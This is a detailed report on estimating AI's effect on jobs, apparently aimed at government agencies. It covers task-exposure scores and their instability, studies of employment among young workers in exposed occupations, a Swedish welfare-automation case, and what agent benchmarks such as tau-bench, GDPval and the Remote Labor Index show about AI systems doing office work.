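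One advert is for a visa caseworker with six tasks. Processing visit visas scored 0.8, remote printing 0.9, complex visa applications 0.6, and three broader tasks, such as managing change, between 0.2 and 0.4. The job scores 0.53 with equal weights and 0.64 with the declining weights. If the manager had listed the same tasks in reverse order, the declining weights would have given about 0.42. Hiring managers told the analysts that they tend to put important tasks first, so giving earlier tasks more weight is reasonable on average but risky for any one job.

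The caseworker's two top-scoring tasks take 53% of the time under this assumption. Ledingham and colleagues count a whole salary as saved only if tasks that score 0.7 or more fill at least 80% of the job. They therefore record no job cut for the caseworker, only a productivity gain of £20,500, which is the value of the time spent on those two tasks. With a threshold of 50%, the same job would count as fully replaceable, saving the whole £38,680 salary.

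For the whole civil service, the 80% rule gives £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains. Only 7,779 of the 193,260 roles in this part of the analysis pass it, about 4%. Elsewhere in the paper, the analysts use the same task ratings to sort the roles into four groups by the average and spread of their scores, and conclude that the highest group, about 18% of roles, could be fully automated.

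The adverts also show how poorly a standard task list can fit a job. Economists score 0.74 on an international task list and 0.65 on the American one. A common cut-off for "automatable" is 0.70, so the job counts as automatable only on the international list. Ledingham and colleagues found 2,773 adverts for economists, and the adverts' scores were spread widely around both figures.

### How far the scores disagree

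Changing the rater can affect a score as much as changing the task list. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer AI models the 2023 instructions and the same tasks. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and the two sets of ratings that differed most agreed on only 57% of tasks. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, depending on which model rated them. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. For the benefits office, the 14% to 51% range would be 22,400 to 81,600 hours a year.

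Scores from more recent models agree more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses different instructions, designed to find out which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Three models from different developers gave average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but models trained on much the same text may share the same errors about what a benefit examiner does.

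The same study offers perhaps the most useful warning for anyone who plans office jobs. Its scores correlate very well with those of 2023 over all tasks, but much less once the researchers remove tasks that AI cannot do for physical reasons:

| The 2023 scores compared with | What the comparison covers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | All tasks | 0.91–0.92 |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | Only tasks without a physical barrier | 0.38–0.43 |
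| Newer index by Mouchel and colleagues | All occupations | 0.85 |
| Observed use of Claude | 756 occupations | 0.64 |

The figure in the first row is high largely because both scores separate manual work from desk work, rating bricklaying low and report-writing high, as any sensible rater would. A benefits office needs to tell one desk task from another. Among desk tasks the correlation is about 0.4, so one score accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other. Some of this disagreement may arise because the two studies define exposure differently.

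Mouchel and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different test. They took only tasks that the 2023 raters had considered feasible for AI and tested whether the ratings could distinguish tasks people use Claude for from tasks they don't. In pairs with one task of each kind, the 2023 ratings ranked the task done with Claude higher about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure for the newer index was 64% to 67%, depending on the version.

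The new ratings also changed some occupations' scores a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The ratings come from seven fairly small AI models, which had to break each task into steps and consider recent news and research before judging what a much stronger system could do. It is hard to be sure that the new score for court reporters is right, but a planner who had relied on the old one would have put them near the top of the list for replacement.

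Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that AI raters disagree most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental with physical work. They suspect that the method works worst where work combines judgement with procedure. Benefit examiners' work largely fits that description. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* adds that researchers cannot yet compare the predictions with outcomes, so they cannot know which scores are correct.

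### Why 0.41 does not mean 41 posts

With a score of 0.41, the benefits office has 160,000 × 0.41 = 65,600 exposed hours a year. At 1,600 hours per examiner, that is the working time of 41 people, which could easily appear in a savings plan as "41 posts".

A task is fully exposed if AI could speed it up by at least half, so it may still take up to half its current time. If all 65,600 hours were fully exposed and AI exactly halved them, the office would save 32,800 hours, the time of about 20 examiners. The Turing Institute's looser definition, activities that AI "could support", includes no specific time saving.

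The 2023 definition also requires the result to be as good as before, but the raters only assumed this. Someone who reads "determine eligibility for benefits" cannot know whether a system would get 1% or 10% of this office's claims wrong. If it got 5% of the 160,000 routine claims wrong and each took an hour to fix, corrections alone would take 8,000 hours.

The formula also adds up tasks as if the office could hand over each one separately, but the steps of a claim depend on one another. If a system gets each of five linked steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all five right in only 77% of claims. An examiner who takes over halfway through must also read the file, which uses up some of the time saved on earlier steps. As Lund and colleagues note, Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations don't really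 break down into tasks.

The raters also don't consider who is allowed to do the work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure measures assess technical feasibility and leave out legal, economic and social obstacles. Refusing a claim could therefore score 1 even in a country where only an official may refuse one. The agency's lawyers have to work from the job inventory to establish who may do each task.

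Checking the system's work also takes time. Five minutes on each of the 200,000 claims would take about 16,700 hours, a quarter of the 65,600 hours that the score covers.

The figure of 41 posts is not a safe maximum. Ratings made for an older model can leave out tasks that a current one does easily. A task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, but AI might complete some of these tasks without any help. Connecting the system to the office's databases could also make the tasks that counted ½ count in full. The office needs measured hours from its own trial to find out how many posts it could do without.

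### Choosing which roles to test first

A large agency may have hundreds of roles but only enough money to test five. Exposure scores are good enough to narrow the choice, especially if the agency also considers how many hours of work each score represents. A score of 0.6 for a team of five represents the hours of three people, while a score of 0.3 for a team of 200 represents the hours of 60, so the larger team is probably the better place to start.

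An agency with a job inventory can also produce more useful scores than the published ones, because it already has a list of its own tasks and their shares of working time and only needs ratings. It could ask AI models from several developers and a few experienced examiners to rate each task separately and give written reasons. Roles in which most of the hours get high ratings from every rater are good candidates for a test. Where the ratings differ widely, the task description may be too vague ("process applications" could cover many kinds of work), and someone should watch the work being done before the agency spends money on a trial.

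In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues propose that raters use outside evidence of what AI systems do, that other people be able to inspect how the raters reached their judgement, and that the scores be rechecked regularly. An agency's evidence could include tests such as the Remote Labor Index, in which AI systems attempt whole pieces of paid work. The agency should date every rating and note which AI system the raters had in mind, so that next year's planners don't treat an old guess as a fact about the job.

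A high exposure score doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. If two roles have similar exposed hours, it makes sense to start with the one where staff can quickly spot and correct errors. For example, sorting incoming post is a safer first trial than stopping payments.

Agencies shouldn't drop low-scoring roles from the list for good. In one version of the index by Mouchel and colleagues, almost a quarter of the tasks for which people demonstrably use Claude were rated 0. Most of these tasks involve some writing, but the worker spends most of the time on something else. A benefits inspector who visits claimants at home might score close to zero and still find it useful to have software that drafts the visit report. The agency could give inspectors that software now without planning to cut any of their posts.

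## Whether exposed jobs have been replaced

In the roughly four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, U.S. occupations with high exposure scores have, on the whole, kept growing. Researchers do find a decline among the youngest workers in those occupations, but it is still unclear how much of it AI caused.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by 2023 exposure score and compared the groups at each age.

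Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its November 2022 level instead of 110%). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample.

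Earlier versions of the paper put the gap at 13% and then 16%, and people still quote those figures. They came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the new, simpler measure. The firm-adjusted estimates still show a gap in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

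Employers mostly achieved the reduction by hiring fewer young people. Mass dismissals would have raised the rate at which young workers leave their jobs, but that rate fell, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere. The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly work on tasks together with Claude. This is probably the paper's best evidence that AI contributed to the gap, because high interest rates or a bad year for graduates would not obviously cause this difference between occupations.

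Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves describe considerable weaknesses in their evidence. In a related comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points when the researchers allow for how many graduates each occupation employs. The 18-point figure is better if a degree is mainly a sign of the kind of desk work AI can do, but the 9-point figure is better if graduates struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. Employment in exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, and about 13 points of its later relative decline only reversed that boom.

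The most awkward check for a government is against the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The table shows how much employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
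| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources agree about banks and consultancies but disagree even about the direction in the group that includes public administration. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Without the weights, the +24.5 shrinks by 13 points but stays positive. These figures can't show whether employment has weakened among young clerks in government offices. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they don't regard this or any other single study as definitive.

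Other American studies have found mixed results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts a study that links exposure with rising employment in whole sectors with one by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release, although some of that trend may have begun earlier.

### A dynamic index and its revision

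In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) built an index that can show whether employment changes as AI gets better, which a fixed score from 2023 cannot. They split the tasks in the American database into about 99,000 subtasks and had three AI models rate each one for four stages of the technology, from the years before chatbots to today's AI agents. They then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare occupations whose scores rose a lot with occupations that employ similar people but whose scores rose less.

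In the November 2026 version, the more exposed occupations did not lose employment overall between early 2023 and early 2026, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for every 12 additional points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computer job. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such decline.

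The details matter more to a benefits agency than the Stanford figures do. Most of the decline is in office support, especially customer service, and among young people without a degree. Software developers and other technical workers, who get most of the press coverage, account for little of it. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so fewer young people seem to have entered them. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

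Remote work could explain some of this decline. Up to half of it disappears when Dominski and colleagues adjust for how common working from home is in each occupation. They do not claim that AI caused the rest.

Lund and colleagues report that an earlier version of the same project linked a 10-point increase in exposure with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The new version, which has a rebuilt index and more than a year of extra data, no longer shows the overall job loss. Staffing plans should therefore not rely on the old figures.

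### Employers that adopted AI in Denmark

The American studies identify which occupations AI could affect but not which employers use it. A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), covers both. It surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, teachers and customer support staff. The latest round, in late 2024, has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours.

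The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in pay or hours among chatbot users since November 2022 and subtracts the change among non-users in the same occupation, which removes any difference that existed all along. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had earned more before chatbots existed. After the subtraction, the effect on earnings and hours is close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut total hours either, and the same 2% limit applies to that estimate.

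Denmark also has fewer young workers in several exposed occupations than it used to, but their share of the workforce did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in that share, or less than a quarter. They suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. If employers did stop hiring for that reason, young people lost positions because of a forecast about AI, and officials would lose theirs for much the same reason under the Dutch plan.

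Most of the chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some employees also had new work because of AI, such as checking its output or writing the rules for its use.

The study's records end in December 2024, when most offices had chatbots but few had agents that could handle a case from start to finish, so it is weak evidence about a system that decides claims in 2028. Its comparison would also miss any effect that adopters and non-adopters shared. It is still the most careful study available of chatbots in their first two years, and register studies from other Nordic countries similarly show little effect on young workers, according to Dominski and colleagues.

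### What "no effect found" leaves open

A study can fail to find job losses because there were none, or because its data are too rough to show them. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (revised November 2026), Meng and Chen worked out which explanation applies to some well-known American results.

Surveys of American workers suggest that AI saved 1.4% to 2.2% of all working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. Even if employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts, total employment would be only about 2% lower, and a study would need very precise data to detect that.

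Meng and Chen describe the link with a simple equation:

change in (log) employment = −q × share of working time spent with AI

If q is 0, AI use leads to no job losses. Workers save roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so in the worst case, where all the savings become job cuts, q is 0.36. The paper repeats a comparison first made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, with an uncertainty range from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. The bottom of that range corresponds to a q of 0.39, which is above 0.36, so the data are compatible with the worst case. The same is true of a second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar of Stanford, where the bottom of the range corresponds to a q of 0.45 and the worst case is 0.35.

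The worst case would have left the exposed occupations roughly 4.6% behind. The study can't rule out a gap that large, since it can't rule out one of 5.0%.

This doesn't mean that the worst case happened. The central estimate is a small gain for exposed occupations, within a range from −5.0% to +7.6%. The calculation also rests on assumptions that could be wrong, for example that the hours people spend with AI are proportional to their occupation's exposure. Meng and Chen made several choices after seeing the results. In one variant, an early simulation excluded the worst case but a far larger one did not, so the margin is thin. Even so, their general point holds that "no significant effect" is informative only alongside the range of effects that the data would have missed.

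The Danish study does better by this standard. If older workers kept their jobs, at most about a third of the time that chatbots saved could have turned into lost jobs for young people, using Meng and Chen's conversion.

The invented benefits office shows how job cuts caused by AI can be too small to detect. If its 100 examiners each saved 2% of their hours, the office would gain 3,200 hours, or two posts. Retirements, budgets and sick leave can easily change its staffing by five posts in a year. An economist who compared it with similar offices would report no effect, even if the manager had cut both posts because of AI.

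International dashboards have the same problem. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines an index that compares growth in hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring. The index can rise because firms hire more AI specialists or because they hire fewer other workers, and readers can't tell which from the published figure. Across 24 European countries, a higher index was associated with employment growth about half a percentage point lower. But the smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times that estimate, and two or three countries accounted for most of the association. Ministers would therefore not be justified in citing the index as evidence for or against job losses.

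### The American federal workforce

Few studies look at government as an employer. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, used personnel records of US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. They gave each occupation a fixed exposure score and averaged the scores across each agency's employees. Then they compared quarterly changes in that average with changes in the staff mix.

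When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a typical change for a quarter, the share of routine staff (administrative, clerical and blue-collar workers) fell by 1.4 percentage points. The share of professional and technical experts rose by 1.5 points. Pay became slightly more compressed, with the median salary moving closer to the average. Pieroni and Rossello Roig interpret this as staff being reallocated rather than displaced.

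Even that is hard to infer from the data. The occupations' scores never change, so an agency's exposure can rise only if its mix of staff changes, which is also what the researchers are trying to explain. An agency that replaced ten warehouse workers with ten accountants would show rising exposure, fewer routine staff and more experts, even if nobody there had used a chatbot. The researchers checked whether this overlap drives the result and think it doesn't. They also state that they measure exposure, not the use of AI. More than half of the study period came before ChatGPT. Because the researchers report shares, a fall in the routine share may mean only that an agency hired more experts.

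Differences between agencies are another reason for caution. Staff at Veterans Affairs moved steadily towards exposed occupations, while staff at the Social Security Administration, which does much the same work as the invented benefits office, moved away from them and then partly returned.

The argument about institutional rules is more useful than the regressions. A private firm that can do the same work with fewer people may dismiss some of them or change their pay. A federal agency has fixed pay scales and employment protection, so its workforce changes mostly through whom it hires and which vacancies it fills. Pieroni and Rossello Roig also model an agency director and a politician with different interests. The director wants good results but also a large organisation, because size brings budget and influence. The politician wants cheaper and better services but is worse off when staffing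 visibly changes in either direction or when people oppose automation.

Whether an agency replaces exposed posts depends largely on whether AI adds to its importance in budget negotiations. If only headcount matters, a director who automates 25 posts ends up with a smaller agency and gains nothing in return, so the director has good reason to find the 25 people other work. Exposed posts could therefore remain long after software could do the work.

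The model is a set of assumptions that the study doesn't test, but the reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. Posts can also disappear before any software is ready, because a government determined to cut can override the usual protections, as the cuts at the General Services Administration and the tax agency showed. In either case, the number of posts is weak evidence of what the software can do.

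### Trelleborg's welfare applications

Direct substitution in government is easier to find in single offices than in national statistics. The most cited case is Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden that began to automate decisions on social assistance in the second half of the 2010s. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, described it in its 2019 report *Automating Society*. Software checks an application against other databases, such as the tax agency's, and issues a decision. The software follows fixed rules and has little in common with today's AI agents. The number of caseworkers handling these applications fell from 11 to 3.

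This looks like clear substitution of eight of 11 caseworkers (73%), but Trelleborg presented the change as a way to give staff more time to help applicants find work. To the extent that the eight caseworkers moved to that work, the municipality changed its service without shrinking its payroll. A finance ministry that wants to book savings would need to know how many of them did.

Outcomes are much less well documented than staffing. The municipality also pointed to a considerable fall in the number of people on social assistance. More of them may have found jobs, helped by the extra staff time or a good labour market. But the system may equally have turned down people who were entitled to help, or some may have given up on the online form. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to measure the error rate before and after the change and find out what happened to the people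 who left the rolls. AlgorithmWatch noted that nobody had yet studied how applicants experienced the automated decisions.

Other Swedish municipalities then set out to copy the model, 14 of them in one pilot project. In one of these, more than half of the caseworkers quit in protest. If success were measured only by the fall in the number of caseworkers, that municipality would have appeared to succeed faster than Trelleborg.

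Trelleborg's experience shows that a small public office can automate most of a narrow, rule-bound process. It probably helped that the tax agency and other bodies already held the data the software needed. An exposure score wouldn't have identified this case, because it doesn't measure whether an office can access the right databases.

### From the whole economy to one office

Exposure scores have predicted fairly well where employers hire fewer young people, especially in clerical and customer service work. They have been much less useful for predicting total employment, and there is little sign so far that high exposure leads to dismissals. This suggests that an agency may first see AI's effect on jobs in its recruitment figures, and that a manager who watches only for redundancies could miss it.

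None of this evidence can settle whether a supplier's promise to one office is true. Suppose one benefits office in 20 uses the agent from the earlier example and manages with 25% fewer examiners, while the other 19 change nothing. Average employment falls by 1.25%, which is too small for any of the studies above to detect, including the Danish one with its limit of 2%. Economists would correctly report no measurable effect, even though the supplier's claim was true in every office that had bought the system.

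A fall in employment does not prove that AI can do the job. Suppose that employment of young benefit examiners fell by 19% across the country. Managers might have frozen recruitment because their budgets shrank, or because they had read that AI would soon do the work. An office that took the fall as proof that the software works could be relying on other offices' guesses.

The studies also average over the good and bad systems that people were using at the time. In *Research on AI and the labor market*, the American think tank Brookings calls findings from current data "necessarily weak signals about the future", which is hard to dispute when AI is improving from month to month. An office that wants to know whether version 2.1 of an agent can decide its routine claims needs results from that version on similar work.

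## What published tests of AI agents show

Exposure scores are guesses about what AI could do with a task, while benchmark scores come from systems that have attempted one. Lund and colleagues consider such direct tests an advance on exposure ratings for that reason. Scores on the benchmarks closest to office work have risen very quickly since 2024. However, none of these benchmarks includes a benefit claim, and the same model can do very well on one and fail almost everything on another. A manager who sees a percentage in a supplier's brochure needs to know which benchmark it came from and what tasks the system attempted.

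### What goes into a score

An agent benchmark consists of a task, tools for doing it, an environment to work in, a grader and a score. Tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, is a good example because its tasks are a little like those of an examiner answering the phones. In a typical task, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. The agent has the shop's written rules and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to look up or change an order. The environment consists of an invented order database and a customer, played by another AI model, who gives the details bit by bit. When the conversation ends, the grader, an ordinary computer program, compares the database with how it should look after a correct exchange. The score is the share of tasks the agent gets right.

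Grading an agent with a program that checks a database takes little work, and the results are hard to dispute, but the program misses anything the database doesn't record, such as a wrong reason for a correct refusal.

When tau-bench came out, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. SuanNi's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 98.0% on the telecoms part of a successor, tau2-bench. The tasks are different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the progress is obvious. When leading models score 98% on a test, it is no longer much use for choosing between them. In τ³-Banking, a newer test in the same family, the agent must also find the relevant rules in a large, unstructured collection of documents, a difficulty that many government offices will recognise.

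TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released at the end of 2024, tests agents in a simulated software company. Its 175 tasks include personnel, finance and administrative work as well as programming, and the agent sometimes has to ask a simulated colleague for missing information. The graders give partial credit for intermediate steps, but the headline score counts only finished tasks. The best agent finished 24% of the tasks at first and 30% in a 2025 update. People still cite those figures in arguments about AI and jobs, but they come from models from early 2025, so an agency can't use them to judge the agents it could buy now.

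*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reports a more recent result on somewhat similar work. It comes from AutomationBench, which tests agents in simulated business software. GPT-6 Astra earned 41.4% of the available marks, more than double the 18.1% earned by the company's previous model.

### Tests built from paid work

The tasks in these benchmarks were invented. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues instead recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to build tasks from work they had done. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which would take an expert seven hours on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to work from. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The score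 is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties.

In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. A later conference poster on *GDPval* by the same team reports roughly 74% for the top model, and SuanNi's article reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. On these tasks, as judged by these graders, the best models went from slightly worse than experienced professionals to clearly better in about a year.

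Artificial Analysis' more recent *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's tasks to compare AI systems with one another and rates them with the Elo system used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of a reference model fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, the leader would win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model. These ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a person.

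GDPval covers five government occupations: recreation workers, compliance officers, supervisors of police and detectives, administrative services managers, and social workers. But the human comparisons cover only a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, so 25 tasks represent all of government. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out any task that requires personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Every benefit claim probably requires at least one of these. The task requests also contain all the necessary background.

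The graders' preferences also complicate the results. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so some verdicts must be matters of taste. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that layout swayed the graders, because models did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. In a letter to a claimant, the right amount matters more than the layout.

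Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses a stricter standard. It consists of 240 projects completed by freelancers on the platform Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the price. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

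When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a sixfold rise in under a year. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Grading | First best result | Later result |
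|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench | Invented customers of a shop and an airline | Program checks the result | Under 50% (2024) | 98.0% on part of a successor (2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | Invented software firm | Checkpoints along the way | 24% (2024) | 30% (2025) |
| GDPval | Professionals' own past work | Experts compare with human work | 47.6% (2025) | 84.9% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | Evaluators apply a client's standard | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

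GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures are meant to show how often the model does at least as well as a paid professional. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, architecture, video or animation, where agents still produce amateurish or incomplete work. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

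The Remote Labor Index includes work such as bathroom design, which benefit examiners don't do, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent would fail at processing claims. The agents' early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to office work. A high GDPval score is weak evidence that an agent would succeed, because the task writers have already gathered the facts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined both benchmarks and a third. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do whole jobs.

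The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not do worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. The fact that a claim takes staff less time is therefore not a reason to think an agent will handle it more safely. An agent may still be safer with half-hour routine claims than with complex ones that take an hour and a half, because the routine claims follow clearer rules.

### Getting the same task right every time

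*Repeat reliability* is the chance that a system gets the same task right on every one of several attempts. If a system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes eight attempts in a row is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. Tau-bench's designers reported this kind of figure alongside the ordinary score. In their shop tasks, GPT-4o passed all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time.

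Testing an agent eight times on each claim shows whether it fails on the same claims every time or at random. Suppose two agents are each right 95% of the time. One always fails on the same 5% of claims, say those from people with two employers, so it would pass all eight attempts on the other 95%. The other fails at random and would pass all eight on only 66%. An office normally decides a claim once, so either agent would get 5,600 of the 112,000 routine claims in the supplier's promise wrong.

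The first agent's errors all affect one group, which may be unlawful, but a good test can reveal the pattern and the office can keep those claims for its examiners. The second agent treats claimants with identical facts differently, and nobody could give an appeals tribunal a reason. The office also can't avoid these errors by excluding one type of claim. If the office recalculated a benefit every month, the second agent would get all twelve months right for only 54% of claimants.

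Real systems fall between these extremes, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam*. This Google benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, where each member is a small variation on the same problem. Every model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of n, the estimated chance that it gets k attempts all right is

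C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on that question. Its chance of getting four attempts all right is 5/15, or 33%. To find the score for a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the figures for its four questions, so the model gets full marks only if it would be right 16 times out of 16.

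The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on this stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If errors were independent, the single-try scores would imply only about 60%. The simple power formula gives too low an estimate here because each model tends to fail repeatedly on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the lost marks came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

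Models that score similarly on a single try can still differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the family measure. A few refusals to answer explain some of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the Artificial Analysis ranking of office work but is 12th out of 18 here, so a buyer's impression of it would depend heavily on which list they read.

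These figures can't be applied to a benefits office. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the set harder for AI than ordinary work. The models also had no tools. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, and nobody measured how consistent they were.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. An office whose claimants send photographs of payslips and hand-ticked forms should test those separately from typed documents. Models also tended to do worst on the types of question that people answered best, so examiners' sense of which claims are easy is a poor guide to where an agent will make mistakes.

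### Six requirements for public-sector tests

In a January 2026 paper, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues examine whether any existing benchmark suits government work. They used theories of public administration and automation to work out what a benchmark would need in order to guide an agency's decision. They refer to six criteria but use five categories to label papers, apparently because they treat the first two requirements in the table as one.

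| Requirement | What it would mean at the benefits office | Agreement between human and AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are meaningful by themselves | Score the income check separately | 29.2% (with the next row) |
| Tasks linked into a process | Let a wrong income figure carry through to the decision letter | – |
| Realistic work | Use the true mix of claims, with payslips missing | 57.7% |
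| Public-sector work | Apply benefit law and require reasons | 79.3% |
| Cost | Report what each decided claim costs | 100.0% |
| Fairness | Compare error rates for different groups of claimants | 78.5% |

The process requirement comes from studies of past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's automated unemployment system MIDAS. These studies often point out that the designers focused on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. A benchmark that gives the agent a complete file has the same flaw, because it leaves out the work of assembling the file.

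Rystrøm and colleagues searched a preprint server and the main machine-learning conferences for papers on agent benchmarks and found about 1,300. They used an AI model to label each paper against the criteria. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Eight benchmarks combined a linked process with work specific to the public sector. They cover court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so none is much help with benefits.

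To check the AI labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves. The last column of the table shows how well their labels matched the AI model's, on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is what chance would produce. Agreement on "process-based" was only 29.2%. The researchers put 8.8% of the papers in that category and the AI model put 27.3% there, which suggests that the model applied the label far too often. The researchers' agreement with one another was only 62.6%, so the concept is somewhat unclear. The count of eight suitable benchmarks is therefore rough.

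They argue that their overall conclusion is safe because people were generally stricter than the AI model. That is true for process and realism, but not for public-sector relevance, where people accepted 23.5% of the papers and the AI model only 15.2%. It may therefore have overlooked some relevant benchmarks. The conclusion survives for a different reason. Since only one paper in about 1,300 reported both cost and fairness, almost every benchmark fails whatever one thinks about the other labels, and on cost and fairness the agreement was good. (A sample of 54 contains only a handful of papers that report either, so "good" rests on few cases.)

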